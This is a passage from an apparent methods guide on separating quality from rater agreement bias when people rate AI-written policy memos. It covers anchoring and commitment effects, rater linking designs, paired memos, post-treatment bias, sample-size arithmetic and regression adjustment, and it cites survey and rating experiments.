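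Anchoring on the stated number works differently. A rater who has just entered 80 on a scale of 0 to 100 may drift towards 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, whichever memo they are reading. Suppose this adds half a point to every score from a supporter and subtracts half a point from every score from an opponent. The gap between raters who agree with a memo and raters who don't then grows by one point for Memo 1, but shrinks by one point for Memo 2, where the opponents are the ones who agree. Across both memos these errors cancel, though supporters look lenient and opponents severe. If every memo in the batch recommends a charge, the errors don't cancel and the estimated agreement effect will be too large.

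Stating a prior before opening the memo makes anchoring more likely. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information and then estimated a quantity. Those who saw a number before the background gave estimates that were, on average, 51% as far from that number as the truth was. The figure was 68% for those who saw the number afterwards, so the earlier number influenced estimates more. However, the researchers supplied the number, and one that raters choose for themselves may not have the same effect.

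Asking raters for a probability could also make them think harder. A rater with a vague liking for the charge may notice how little they know about it and read both memos more patiently, which would make the agreement effect smaller. But Edwards and Smith found that people spend extra effort refuting arguments they dislike, so more thought could also make the effect larger.

### Experiments in which people stuck to their first answer

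Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that people who wrote down an estimate before receiving new information ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who didn't. Their earlier working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), describes an experiment of this kind in detail.

In the working paper, 54 students at the University of Bonn estimated the number of peas in a bowl. The bowl held 3,000, and anyone within 5% of that earned €10. One group of 28 wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter recorded. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Before giving a final estimate, everyone read on a sheet that the average estimate of an earlier group was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth.

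In the group that had written nothing, 54% gave final estimates within 300 peas of the suggested figure, compared with about 28% of the group that had already committed to an estimate. The committed group's final estimates were also 512 peas further from the truth on average. Most of that group had ignored good information, since only 5 of the 28 had started out closer to 3,000 than the suggested figure was. Falk and Zimmermann argue that extra effort can't explain this, because it should have improved the estimates. The size of the difference is uncertain, as there were so few students and their estimates ranged from 500 to 5,800.

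An answer can have this influence even when no money depends on it. In another experiment, half of 64 students answered a hypothetical question, in the middle of an unrelated questionnaire, about how much of €15 they would donate to charity. Later, all 64 had a real €15 to divide. Those who had answered the hypothetical question gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 for those who had not. Almost two-thirds of those who had answered it gave exactly the amount they had named.

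The working paper also contains a small opinion survey, which is closer to the council's case. Students read about a murder and said whether they would approve of imprisoning the murderer for life without release. Of the 48 who answered only this question, 92% approved. Another 47 first said whether they agreed that everybody deserves a second chance, including dangerous criminals, and 68% of them approved. Falk and Zimmermann attribute the drop to a desire for consistency, but the extra question also reminded those students of an argument for mercy, so priming could explain some of it. Either way, an evaluator shouldn't put an argument into a question that asks for a prior. "Should the city charge drivers in order to clean up its air?" would probably affect the ratings more than "Should the city introduce the proposed charge?"

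Raters may also care more about consistency if someone will compare their answers. In another experiment, students estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Their two estimates differed by 54 on average, but by 17 when another student was going to choose one of two students for a paid task based only on the gap between each one's estimates. This suggests hiding evaluators' priors and scores from their colleagues. That may not remove the pressure, because the 2018 article attributes the effect of writing down an estimate to an *internal* desire to act consistently.

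### Large survey experiments

Political scientists have examined the same problem because asking for people's opinions both before and after showing them a message makes its effect much easier to detect. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared this approach with the usual one of asking only afterwards. Across six studies, the two tended to give the same results. In one of them, many people who had changed their answer said that their opinion hadn't changed. Clifford and colleagues took this as a sign that people often can't be consistent with their first answer because they don't remember it.

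Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163 adults in the United States and did find a difference. Participants came from AmeriSpeak, a survey panel that recruits people at random, and from Prolific and Lucid, panels that people sign up to. Each participant took part in six experiments, giving their opinion once in two of them, chosen at random, and twice in the other four.

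In one experiment, some participants were told that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. On Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people gave their opinion only afterwards, and by 0.068, or 39% less, when they had also given it before. The table shows the change in the measured effect for all six experiments.

| Experiment | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
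|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | −26% | −39% | −12% |
| Importing prescription drugs | −56% | −25% | −30% |
| Genetically modified organisms | −20% | −10% | −14% |
| Anti-poverty spending | −21% | −33% | −20% |
| Affirmative action | −17% | −43% | −15% |
| Location of an opioid clinic | −11% | +77% | +8% |

The effect was smaller for people who had given an opinion first in 16 of the 18 comparisons, although only five of those reductions were statistically significant on their own. When Jordan and colleagues pooled all 18, the reduction was 20.0% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). The clinic experiment on Prolific showed a strong difference in the opposite direction, and nobody has explained why. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the paper, also reports consistent reductions.

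Smaller studies can easily miss a difference of this size. If an evaluator needs 40 ratings to detect an agreement effect, detecting a 20% difference in that effect between two halves of a panel, with the same reliability, would take about 4,000. The difference is a fifth as large as the effect, and its standard error is twice that of an estimate from the whole panel, so the sample has to be (5 × 2)² = 100 times bigger. Clifford and colleagues' combined samples were roughly a tenth the size of Jordan's, which may be why they did not detect a difference.

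The smaller effect in the surveys means that people's opinions stayed closer to what they had already said. If ratings follow the same pattern, raters who have stated a prior would be harder to impress with a memo that opposes it, so their agreement effect would be larger, not smaller, than that of raters who weren't asked.

#### Time between the questions

Researchers usually try to limit this problem by putting unrelated questions between the two answers so that people forget the first. Jordan and colleagues varied the gap from nothing to about 20 survey items. A longer gap didn't help, and each extra item reduced the measured effect by about 1.4% of its average size. Some of the items in between were other experiments that also asked for opinions twice, which may have taught people what to expect. Even so, an evaluator has little reason to add ten minutes of filler between the question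 about the charge and the memo.

Memory may still matter. In three of the experiments, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since earlier in the survey. Giving an opinion first made the message's effect 54% smaller among people whose reply matched their two recorded answers, but only 2% smaller among the rest. That fits the idea that people have to remember an answer to stick to it. But the message itself affects who ends up in which group, because people who change their minds are more likely to misreport the change, and Jordan and colleagues call the result suggestive. They found no sign that people who took many surveys responded to the first question differently from people who took few.

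Sheagley and Clifford (2025) compared asking about *moderators* just before a message with asking about them in an earlier wave of the survey, days or weeks before. Moderators are characteristics, such as party loyalty, that may change how strongly a message affects someone. The results were similar in nearly every case, and the exception was racial resentment. This comparison is closer to the council's situation than the others because a prior about the charge is a moderator. It affects how a rater responds to the memo, but it isn't the question the rater answers at the end. A congestion charge is a less sensitive subject than race for most people, though perhaps not for shopkeepers who expect to lose many customers.

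#### What a finding of no difference is worth

It is risky to ignore reactivity just because raters who state a belief first do not differ significantly from raters who don't. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows the problem with a related test. It covers experiments in which each person answers two versions of a question in random order, so the first version may affect the answer to the second. Liu and Zhang took data from Clifford and colleagues in which a standard test for this carryover was not significant, and lowered one group's second answers by 0.2 points on a three-point scale. The test was still not significant, but a carryover of 0.2 in only one group shifts the combined estimate by 0.1, and the effect in the original data was only 0.28.

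Liu and Zhang advise researchers to give reasons for thinking the carryover is balanced, and to report how unbalanced it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. An evaluator who wants to use one panel's agreement effect to adjust another's ratings could similarly calculate how far apart *δ*₁ and *δ*₀ would have to be to reverse the ranking of the two memos.

### Committing beforehand as a way to reduce bias

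Stating something in advance can also make people fairer. For his psychology dissertation, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), Charles Ebersole asked people to predict how well they would do on a set of difficult anagrams. Some predicted before the task, and others reported a prediction after it. The predictions made beforehand were further from the actual scores, and the people who made them changed their view of their own verbal ability more.

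This is also a reason not to ask for the prior after the rating as a way to avoid reactivity. People who reported a prediction late gave one that fitted what had happened. Similarly, a rater who has just read a persuasive memo may remember having been more favourable to the charge than they were. The agreement score would then partly measure how well the memo persuaded them.

In the final study, Ebersole had people commit to an evaluation of new scientific studies before they knew the results. Their initial beliefs were then no longer linked to their evaluations of the evidence, and they changed their beliefs more. The results may differ from the earlier ones because Falk and Zimmermann's students committed to an answer, which gave them something to defend. Ebersole's participants committed to a judgment of how good the research was, and people who have approved a method find it harder to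 dismiss when it produces an unwelcome result.

The council could do the equivalent by having raters score a memo's data and reasoning before they read its recommendation. This might reduce the agreement effect, leaving less to adjust for afterwards. It would only work when the data and reasoning can be separated from the recommendation, though. Raters may guess the recommendation from a section on falling bus speeds and rising pollution, for example.

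### Judging before seeing an AI system's answer

Researchers who study how people use AI systems often record a person's own judgment first, so they can see what the AI system's answer changed. Some experiments also test whether making that judgment first affects how people use the answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in which some participants predicted a risk before seeing an AI system's recommendation and could then revise their prediction, while others saw the recommendation with the question. The original researchers concluded that the two groups behaved similarly. In the reanalysis, the people who predicted first were closer to the best level of reliance on the recommendations, but they weren't necessarily better at telling whether they or the AI system was more likely to be right.

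Making a first judgment doesn't stop people from taking advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, saw an AI system's suggestion and then assessed the case again. On average they moved about halfway to the suggestion, giving their own first assessment only slightly more weight, whether or not the change improved their answer. The study doesn't show how much of that weight came from stating the first assessment, because experts who kept theirs private might have given it just as much.

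Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave people transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw an AI system's guess and could then switch to it. One of the AI advisers was right only 20% of the time, worse than picking at random. People who didn't know this followed it often enough to end up less accurate than they had been on their own, so the wish to stick to a first guess was too weak to protect them from bad advice.

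Bhattacharya and colleagues chose the game show partly because hardly anyone has strong beliefs about its contestants, so a guess about them is easy to give up. I expect people to be more reluctant to give up an opinion about driving into their own city, and the pea experiment suggests that stating the opinion first would make them even more reluctant.

### How far the findings apply to ratings of advice

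None of these experiments compared ratings of AI advice from people who had stated a belief with ratings from a random group who hadn't. Several of the chatbot studies described earlier recorded everyone's opinions beforehand, so they can't show whether asking changed the ratings.

The survey experiments show that people are slower to change an opinion they have already given, but a rater can keep an opinion and still give the opposing memo a fair score. Reactivity should therefore be weaker in ratings than in the surveys. However, ratings are vaguer than opinions, since few people know exactly what separates a 6 from a 7 for a policy memo, so the earlier question could more easily shift them slightly.

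The survey participants also answered each question at most twice. A rater on a real panel may state one prior and then score 50 memos on the same subject. By the tenth memo, the rater may have forgotten the question, and the agreement effect would then drift back towards *δ*₀. Alternatively, the rater may have settled into a role as the panel's supporter of the charge. An evaluator could check for either pattern by comparing early ratings with late ones, as long as each rater sees the memos in a random order.

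Until someone runs the missing comparison, a few simple precautions make sense. The evaluator can collect priors some days before the rating session and use a labelled scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly favour" so that raters have no number to carry over to their scores. The evaluator can also randomly vary when raters state their priors, as the next section describes, though a panel of six would be far too small to detect a difference like the one in Jordan's surveys.

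## How to assign advice to raters so that agreement can be told apart from quality

Suppose that only the four supporters of the congestion charge had scored the council's two memos. Each gave Memo 1 an 8 and Memo 2 a 5. Leaving severity and noise aside, the equation for a rating becomes

8 = *q*₁ + *δ*

5 = *q*₂ − *δ*

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many answers fit. If *δ* is 0, Memo 1 is better by 8 to 5. If *δ* is 1.5, the memos are equally good at 6.5, and if *δ* is 2, Memo 2 is better by 7 to 6. Recruiting another hundred supporters would make the averages more precise but would not rule out any of these answers.

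The opponents' scores for the same two memos add the missing information:

4 = *q*₁ − *δ*

9 = *q*₂ + *δ*

Supporters scored Memo 1 four points higher than opponents did. That gap equals 2*δ*, so *δ* is 2, and the qualities are 6 and 7.

Raters score both memos so that strictness is not mistaken for bias. If the opponents had scored only Memo 1, the 4-point gap could have meant that they were strict but unbiased. But strict raters would also have marked Memo 2 down, and the opponents gave it a 9.

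If all the raters share a prior, *A* varies only between memos, and the evaluator can't separate its effect from differences in quality. If all the memos recommend the same thing, *A* varies only between raters, and the evaluator can't separate its effect from differences in severity. The evaluator needs supporters and opponents, memos on both sides, and scores from both camps for the same memos. A single opponent is enough to calculate an estimate, but the estimate then depends on how that one person scores.

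### Linking the raters

When there are too many memos for every rater to read them all, the evaluator can compare raters who scored different memos only through memos that more than one rater scored. If Ann and Ben both scored one memo, and Ben and Cara both scored another, the evaluator can compare Ann's severity with Cara's through Ben's.

Winsteps' *Subsets.txt*, an example file for the rating-analysis program Facets, shows what happens without such links. Two judges rate three junior scientists for creativity, and two other judges rate four more. Betty has the highest average, 6.3 out of 9, but her judges may just have been lenient, and no analysis of these ratings can show whether they were. As Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* explains, comparisons within each group are still sound, but comparisons between the groups are arbitrary, because the program could raise every estimate in one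 group by the same amount and fit the data equally well.

The memos that both camps score should include some for and some against the charge. Suppose the only shared memo makes no recommendation, while only supporters score Memo 1 and only opponents score Memo 2. Comparing the camps' scores on the shared memo shows whether one is stricter, but *δ* remains unknown because everyone who scored a memo with a recommendation agreed with it.

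Each rater needs to score only a small number of shared items. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020), 11,143 people labelled 50,070 social media comments. Each person labelled 20 ordinary comments and six from a shared reference set, which was enough to estimate each person's strictness. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) later used 70 of the reference comments, each with more than 200 sets of human labels, to compare nine AI models with the human raters. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, a study of a spoken English test, all the raters in a scoring session scored six benchmark tapes as well as their normal workload. The smaller sets of tapes tested also gave at least the minimum connection between raters needed to compare them.

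In *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) compared ways of arranging the overlap between raters' assignments. When two raters scored every examinee, it made little difference whether each rater shared examinees with many colleagues or only two. When most examinees had one rater, the estimates were most precise if every rater scored the same linking set.

In a hypothetical plan for the council, 40 supporters and 20 opponents each score ten of 34 memos. Everyone scores the same four, two on each side, and six of the other 30. The evaluator assigns those six at random within each camp, but balances the assignments so that eight supporters and four opponents score each of the 30 memos. To do this, the evaluator must know the raters' priors before handing out the memos, which is another reason to collect the priors some days ahead.

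Plans like this go wrong when raters drop out or swap assignments. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* therefore recommends starting the analysis as soon as the first ratings arrive, while someone can still send a missing memo to the right rater. Once all the ratings are in, the evaluator can repair a gap only by making an assumption, such as that the two groups of memos are equally good on average. That is reasonable if the memos were assigned at random, but not if the opponents chose which ones to read.

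### Randomising agreement with paired memos

Supporters and opponents may differ in more than their opinion of the charge. If supporters care more about clean air and Memo 1 contains more pollution figures, they may score it higher for that evidence. The calculation above would count that preference as part of the agreement effect.

Evaluators can't assign raters' beliefs at random. Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, considers the general case, in which experimenters randomise what people receive but not the characteristic that may change their response. One remedy is to adjust for other differences between raters with opposing beliefs, such as age or car ownership, but this leaves out any difference the evaluator didn't measure.

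The evaluator can randomise the recommendation. For each topic, someone writes two versions of a memo with the same evidence, length and style but opposite recommendations. For example, one version recommends the charge and the other opposes it, both using the same pollution figures. A coin toss decides which version each rater reads, so a supporter of the charge is equally likely to read a recommendation they agree with or one they disagree with.

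*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) used the opposite arrangement. Its 285 participants in the United States read advice with the same facts, figures, recommendation and core reasoning, written in the style of an AI system, an expert or an online community. Each participant judged four scenarios, and the researchers rotated the versions across groups. The council could rotate its versions the same way across topics such as the charge, a parking levy and a bus lane. Each rater should see only one version per topic, since anyone who saw both would notice the manipulation. Over several topics, most raters would agree with some memos and disagree with others, so each person's severity would largely cancel out when the two sets of ratings are compared.

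The average scores for one pair then give *δ* directly:

supporters' average for the "for" version − their average for the "against" version = quality gap + 2*δ*

opponents' average for the "for" version − their average for the "against" version = quality gap − 2*δ*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 4*δ*. The *quality gap*, the difference in quality between the two versions, cancels even if it isn't zero.

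When raters judge paired memos for and against the same proposal, any difference in quality between the memos cancels out only if supporters and opponents see the same difference. The same evidence rarely supports opposite conclusions equally well, and the two groups may not notice the same weaknesses. If bus speeds have fallen for ten years, a memo opposing a congestion charge has to explain the fall away. A supporter who knows the bus data may mark the memo down for that reason, while an opponent who doesn't know the data overlooks the flaw. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise experiments that attach identical methods to welcome and unwelcome conclusions. Switching the conclusion changes other things that affect people's reasoning, so a difference in ratings doesn't prove that people reasoned towards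 the answer they wanted. Paired memos measure how much agreement raises a rating, whatever the reason.

Medical advice is harder to handle because one recommendation may be right. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendations more when they matched their own initial diagnoses, and those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that didn't match. Some of that scepticism may be justified, because a recommendation that contradicts a good clinician is more likely to be wrong.

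For the council, the evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing topics with mixed evidence. People who won't rate the memos can also judge beforehand how well the evidence supports each conclusion, and the writer can revise any pair in which they judge one conclusion to be better supported than the other.

### Testing whether the question changes the rating

Paired memos also help to measure reactivity. In 1949 the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed a four-group experiment to test whether a pretest changes people's later responses. In the council's version, two groups state a prior and two don't. In each pair, one group reads the memo for the charge and the other reads the memo against it. If asking for a prior has no effect, the gap between the two memos' ratings should be about the same whether or not raters stated one.

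But the evaluator doesn't know the priors of the groups that weren't asked, so can't calculate *δ*₀, the agreement effect among them. The evaluator can only measure the change in the average gap, which depends on the panel's make-up. With the previous section's invented values of 2 points for *δ*₁ and 1.6 for *δ*₀, asking would widen the gap by 0.27 points on a panel with two supporters for every opponent. On a balanced panel, the changes in the two camps would cancel and the gap would stay the same, even though the agreement effect had grown by a quarter.

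To calculate *δ*₀, the evaluator needs priors from people whose ratings the question hasn't affected. One way to get them is to ask the question in an earlier session. *Bias in the Loop* used this timing in an experiment with 2,784 people, surveying some of them about their attitudes to AI a week before all participants checked figures that an AI system had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Separating the sessions gives people time to forget the question, though some raters won't return and others may change their minds in between.

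Another way is to have a random half of the raters state their prior before reading the memo and the other half after rating it. Stating a prior can't affect the second half's ratings, but the memo may have changed the beliefs they report.

| When raters state their prior | What the evaluator gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Just before reading | A prior that the memo can't have changed | The question may change the rating |
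| After rating | A rating that the question can't have changed | The memo may change the stated prior |
| Before for a random half, after for the rest | A comparison of the two timings | Each half keeps its own problem |
| In an earlier session | A prior the memo can't have changed, and time to forget the question | Raters may drop out or change their minds |

### Why a belief stated afterwards misleads

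Sorting people by something that the experiment may have changed causes *post-treatment bias*. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate it with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout. Suppose researchers measure students' interest in politics after the class and compare only students with low interest. Those who took the class and still have low interest are the hardest to engage. The low-interest students who didn't take it include many whose interest it would have raised. The class may then appear to reduce voting. Montgomery and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals. In nine, the researchers' own analysis showed that the experiment had changed the variable they conditioned on.

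For the council, the error can go either way. Suppose 50 supporters and 50 opponents read Memo 1. The supporters all give it 8 and the opponents average 4, so if the two groups are equally strict, *δ* is half the gap, or 2. Now suppose the memo persuades ten opponents, who will call themselves supporters if the evaluator asks their position after they have read it.

Suppose 50 supporters score a memo 8, and ten of the 50 opponents change their minds after reading it and are recorded as supporters. If those ten also scored it 8 while the other 40 scored it 3, the recorded supporters average 8 and the recorded opponents average 3. The estimate of *δ*, half the gap between the two averages, rises from 2 to 2.5. If instead all 50 opponents scored it 4, the 60 recorded supporters average 7.33, and the estimate falls to 1.67. The evaluator would see only the final answers and couldn't tell whether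 the estimate was too high or too low.

### What the three designs can establish

Asking raters for their priors before they read the memo can affect their ratings, and asking afterwards means the memo can affect the priors they report. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, worked out how much each design by itself reveals about the *interaction*, which here is the difference between supporters and opponents in how much the recommendation changes their scores. Measuring it without either bias would require ratings unaffected by the question and priors unaffected by the memo, and no single rater can supply both in one session.

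They worked with yes-or-no outcomes, so the council would record, for example, whether each rater gave a memo at least 6. The interaction can then lie anywhere from −2 to 2. Asking beforehand leaves that whole range possible, because every rater might have answered differently without the question. Asking afterwards leaves a range at least as wide as −1 to 1. Randomly placing the question before or after shows what share of raters started on each side, but not whether the interaction is positive or negative. Without further assumptions, none of the three designs can prove that raters favour advice they agree with.

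These results allow for extreme cases, such as a question that turns every supporter into an opponent. Blackwell and colleagues regard such cases as unlikely and offer three assumptions that narrow the ranges:

- Asking first can change ratings in only one direction.
- Reading the advice can change stated beliefs in only one direction.
- The control version of the advice doesn't change beliefs at all.

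All three assumptions fit the council's memos badly. Asking raters about the charge might lead supporters to rate Memo 1 more generously and opponents to rate it more harshly. The two versions of a paired memo push beliefs in opposite directions, and neither is neutral. Adding a third version that describes the proposal without recommending anything would make the last assumption more believable.

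*Sensitivity analysis* is more practical. The evaluator works out how many people would have to react to the question to overturn the result, rather than assuming that nobody does. If asking first changes ratings in only one direction, the sign of the interaction is secure as long as the interaction is more than twice the largest share of raters affected in any group. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of supporters rate the "for" version at least 6 and 40% rate the "against" version that high, compared with 20% and 70% of opponents. The difference between versions is 0.4 for supporters and −0.5 for opponents, so the interaction is 0.9. The question would have to change the verdicts of at least 45% of raters in at least one group to put the sign in doubt. If it can change ratings in either direction, the limit halves to 22.5%, which is still a large share for one question to affect.

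Estimates of smaller interactions are less reliable. Blackwell and colleagues applied the method to a survey in Kenya's Rift Valley that tested whether voters who felt insecure about their land responded more to a politician's appeals about land. The simple estimates of the difference were 25 to 50 percentage points. Among people who answered the land question after the speech, the sign of the difference became uncertain once the analysis allowed for the possibility that the question's timing had changed 7% of the answers.

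An evaluator can combine these designs by asking all raters for their priors some weeks ahead, then asking a random half again just before they read the memo. This records every rater's prior before the memo can change it, and lets the evaluator compare raters with and without a fresh reminder. It still assumes that the effect of the first question has worn off by the time raters read the memo, but Blackwell and colleagues note evidence that some priming effects last for weeks.

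### How many ratings the comparison needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether asking for a prior raises or lowers ratings by half a point, when individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, which is its *power*. The number of ratings needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 251,

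or about 502 in all. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The true shift must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of experiments to pass.

The calculation requires 502 *independent* ratings, in effect one each from 502 people. If 50 people score ten memos each, the evaluator has 500 ratings but much less information. A strict rater is strict about all ten memos, so the tenth score partly repeats what the first nine have shown. The required total grows by a factor of

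1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of memos per rater and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With ten memos each and an invented *ρ* of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the evaluator needs about 1,860 ratings from 186 people. Giving each person more memos helps less and less. Even with an unlimited supply, the comparison would still need about 151 raters.

This penalty applies because each rater has either stated a prior or not, so the comparison is between different people. The agreement effect is easier to estimate because the same person can score memos they agree with and memos they don't, which cancels out how harshly they score in general.

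The number of ratings needed depends even more on the size of the effect. In the running example, ratings of a matching memo are 4 points higher than ratings of an equally good memo that opposes the rater's prior. The same formula gives about eight independent ratings in total to detect that gap, although it is too optimistic for such small numbers. If the gap were 4 points among raters who stated a prior and 3.2 among those who didn't, as in the invented figures above, detecting the 0.8-point difference would take about 785 independent ratings. A single council is unlikely to recruit that many people, but several councils could pool their results if they used the same question and rating scale.

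## Adjusting ratings by regression on agreement

Once supporters and opponents have both scored memos on each side, the evaluator can estimate the agreement effect and subtract it. The simplest tool is linear regression, which fits the equation from the first section to all the ratings at once:

rating = memo quality − rater severity + *b* × *A* + error

Software uses the ratings and agreement scores to estimate a quality for each memo, a severity for each rater and a single slope, *b*, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The slope is the estimate of *δ*, and the other terms mean what they did in the first section. Severities only have meaning relative to one another, so the evaluator sets their average to zero.

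### Solving the running example by hand

For the council's two memos, the regression gives *b* = 2, the same slope as the equations in the previous section. Both camps' ratings average 6.5 over the two memos, so neither camp is stricter.

The adjusted mean is the raw mean minus *b* times the average agreement score:

| | Raw mean | Average *A* | *b* × average *A* | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
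| Memo 1 (for the charge) | 6.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Memo 2 (against the charge) | 6.33 | −0.33 | −0.67 | 7 |

Memo 2 now leads by a point. As the first section showed, any slope above 0.5 would have reversed the order.

These invented scores fit the equation exactly, but real scores won't, so the software will give a range for *b* as well as a best estimate. If the range ran from 0.3 to 3.7, it would include values on both sides of 0.5, and the evaluator couldn't tell which memo was better. The range for the quality gap is the one to report, because it also includes the noise in the raw scores.

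Linear regression can also produce adjusted ratings outside the scale. If a rater opposes a memo but still gives it a 9, the adjusted rating is 11 out of 10. The item-response models in the next section address this problem and also account for differences in how raters use the points on the scale.

### Whose score the adjusted rating is

The adjusted means of 6 and 7 are the scores a neutral rater would give. An evaluator can use the same estimates to predict other people's scores by adding *b* × *A* back in.

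| Reference point | Memo 1 | Memo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral rater | 6 | 7 |
| A panel with equal numbers of supporters and opponents | 6 | 7 |
| The average member of the actual panel, two-thirds in favour | 6.67 | 6.33 |
| A supporter of the charge | 8 | 5 |
| City residents, if 40% favour the charge (invented) | 5.6 | 7.4 |

"The average rater" is a risky choice. If it means the average member of this panel, including that member's lean towards the charge, the calculation returns the raw means. Statistical software often reports *estimated marginal means*, which *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), a comparison of search systems, uses to average over differences between datasets. Averaging over raters in the same way removes their severities, but the evaluator still has to choose a value of *A*. The row for residents predicts how the public would receive each memo,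 which a council may want to know, but it doesn't measure quality.

The reference point can change a finding on real data. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write notes for Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users add corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. They compared 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings, which they coded as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. X gives each rater a number for their viewpoint, negative for left-leaning and positive for right-leaning. If *f* is that number, the estimated advantage of the AI notes is

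0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*².

At the centre, where *f* = 0, the AI notes lead by 0.104. The lead is 0.100 for a rater at −0.5 but only 0.013 for one at +0.5, so the figure for the centre doesn't show that right-leaning raters saw little difference. X estimates *f* from people's past ratings and never asks for their beliefs. A later section examines this method.

### Raters and memos as random effects

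A panel of 60 raters adds 60 severities to the equation, and the evaluator may have only a few ratings to estimate each one from. A *mixed model* helps by treating the severities as *random effects*, draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates the width of the curve and pulls each rater's estimated severity towards zero, more strongly for raters with few ratings. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

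In Li and Bakker's model, severities have a standard deviation of 0.160 and the leftover error has one of 0.304. For a rater with *n* ratings, the share of their apparent severity that survives is approximately

*n* × 0.160² ÷ (*n* × 0.160² + 0.304²),

which is 45% for three ratings and 85% for 20. Three harsh ratings may be bad luck, but 20 probably aren't.

The choice of random effects can change the estimate. Li and Bakker's estimate of 0.104 comes from a model with a random effect for each note. When they used one for each post instead, the estimate fell to 0.066, although the AI notes still scored higher.

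Random effects are useful for memos if the council wants to judge the AI system that wrote them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, separates a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all the similar questions it might face. The researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider one. Mixed models gave narrower ranges for the wider accuracy than simple averages did, but they require more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to state. The guidance covers benchmark questions, not human ratings. The council's equivalent of stating assumptions would be to publish the equation, the reference point and the wording of the question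 about priors.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) splits the variation in AI judges' scores into parts, including one for judges that favour a particular system. Adding test items doesn't reduce that part; only adding judges does. The same arithmetic applies to people. If one of six council raters likes the style of one AI system, scoring another hundred memos won't remove the effect of that preference. Automated judges also have their own version of the agreement effect. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that they tend to give higher grades to models from their own family, and proposes a regression that evaluates the models and the judge together.

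Treating severities as random assumes that severity is unrelated to agreement. Suppose supporters of the charge are a point more lenient than opponents, *δ* is 2, and every memo recommends the charge. Their ratings will differ by 5 points on each memo, and a mixed model will estimate *b* as 2.5 without any warning. If the evaluator gives each rater a fixed severity instead, the software can't estimate *b*, which is the correct result for those data. When the batch has memos on both sides, the evaluator can remove the problem either by using fixed severities or by adding each rater's average agreement score to the mixed model as a second covariate.

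### A separate slope for each rater

Some raters may favour their own side more than others do. The evaluator can let each rater have their own slope and treat the slopes as random effects too, so that each one moves towards the panel's average. The weight on a rater's own data is

variance of true slopes ÷ (variance of true slopes + squared standard error of this rater's slope).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the average slope is 2, true slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 2 points. A rater scores four memos, two on each side, and their own slope is 4. Its standard error is 1, so the weight on it is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2 and the estimate is 2.4. If the rater had scored 40 memos, the weight would be 0.71 and the estimate 3.4. With two memos per rater, as in the running example, separate slopes for each rater would be mostly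 noise.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether personality, age, gender, attitude to AI and other traits changed how much people preferred an AI answer that took their side. For ratings of quality, no trait had a reliable effect after a correction for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that evaluators share a common slope, because detecting differences between slopes takes much larger samples than detecting the slope itself.

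### When agreement and disagreement have different effects

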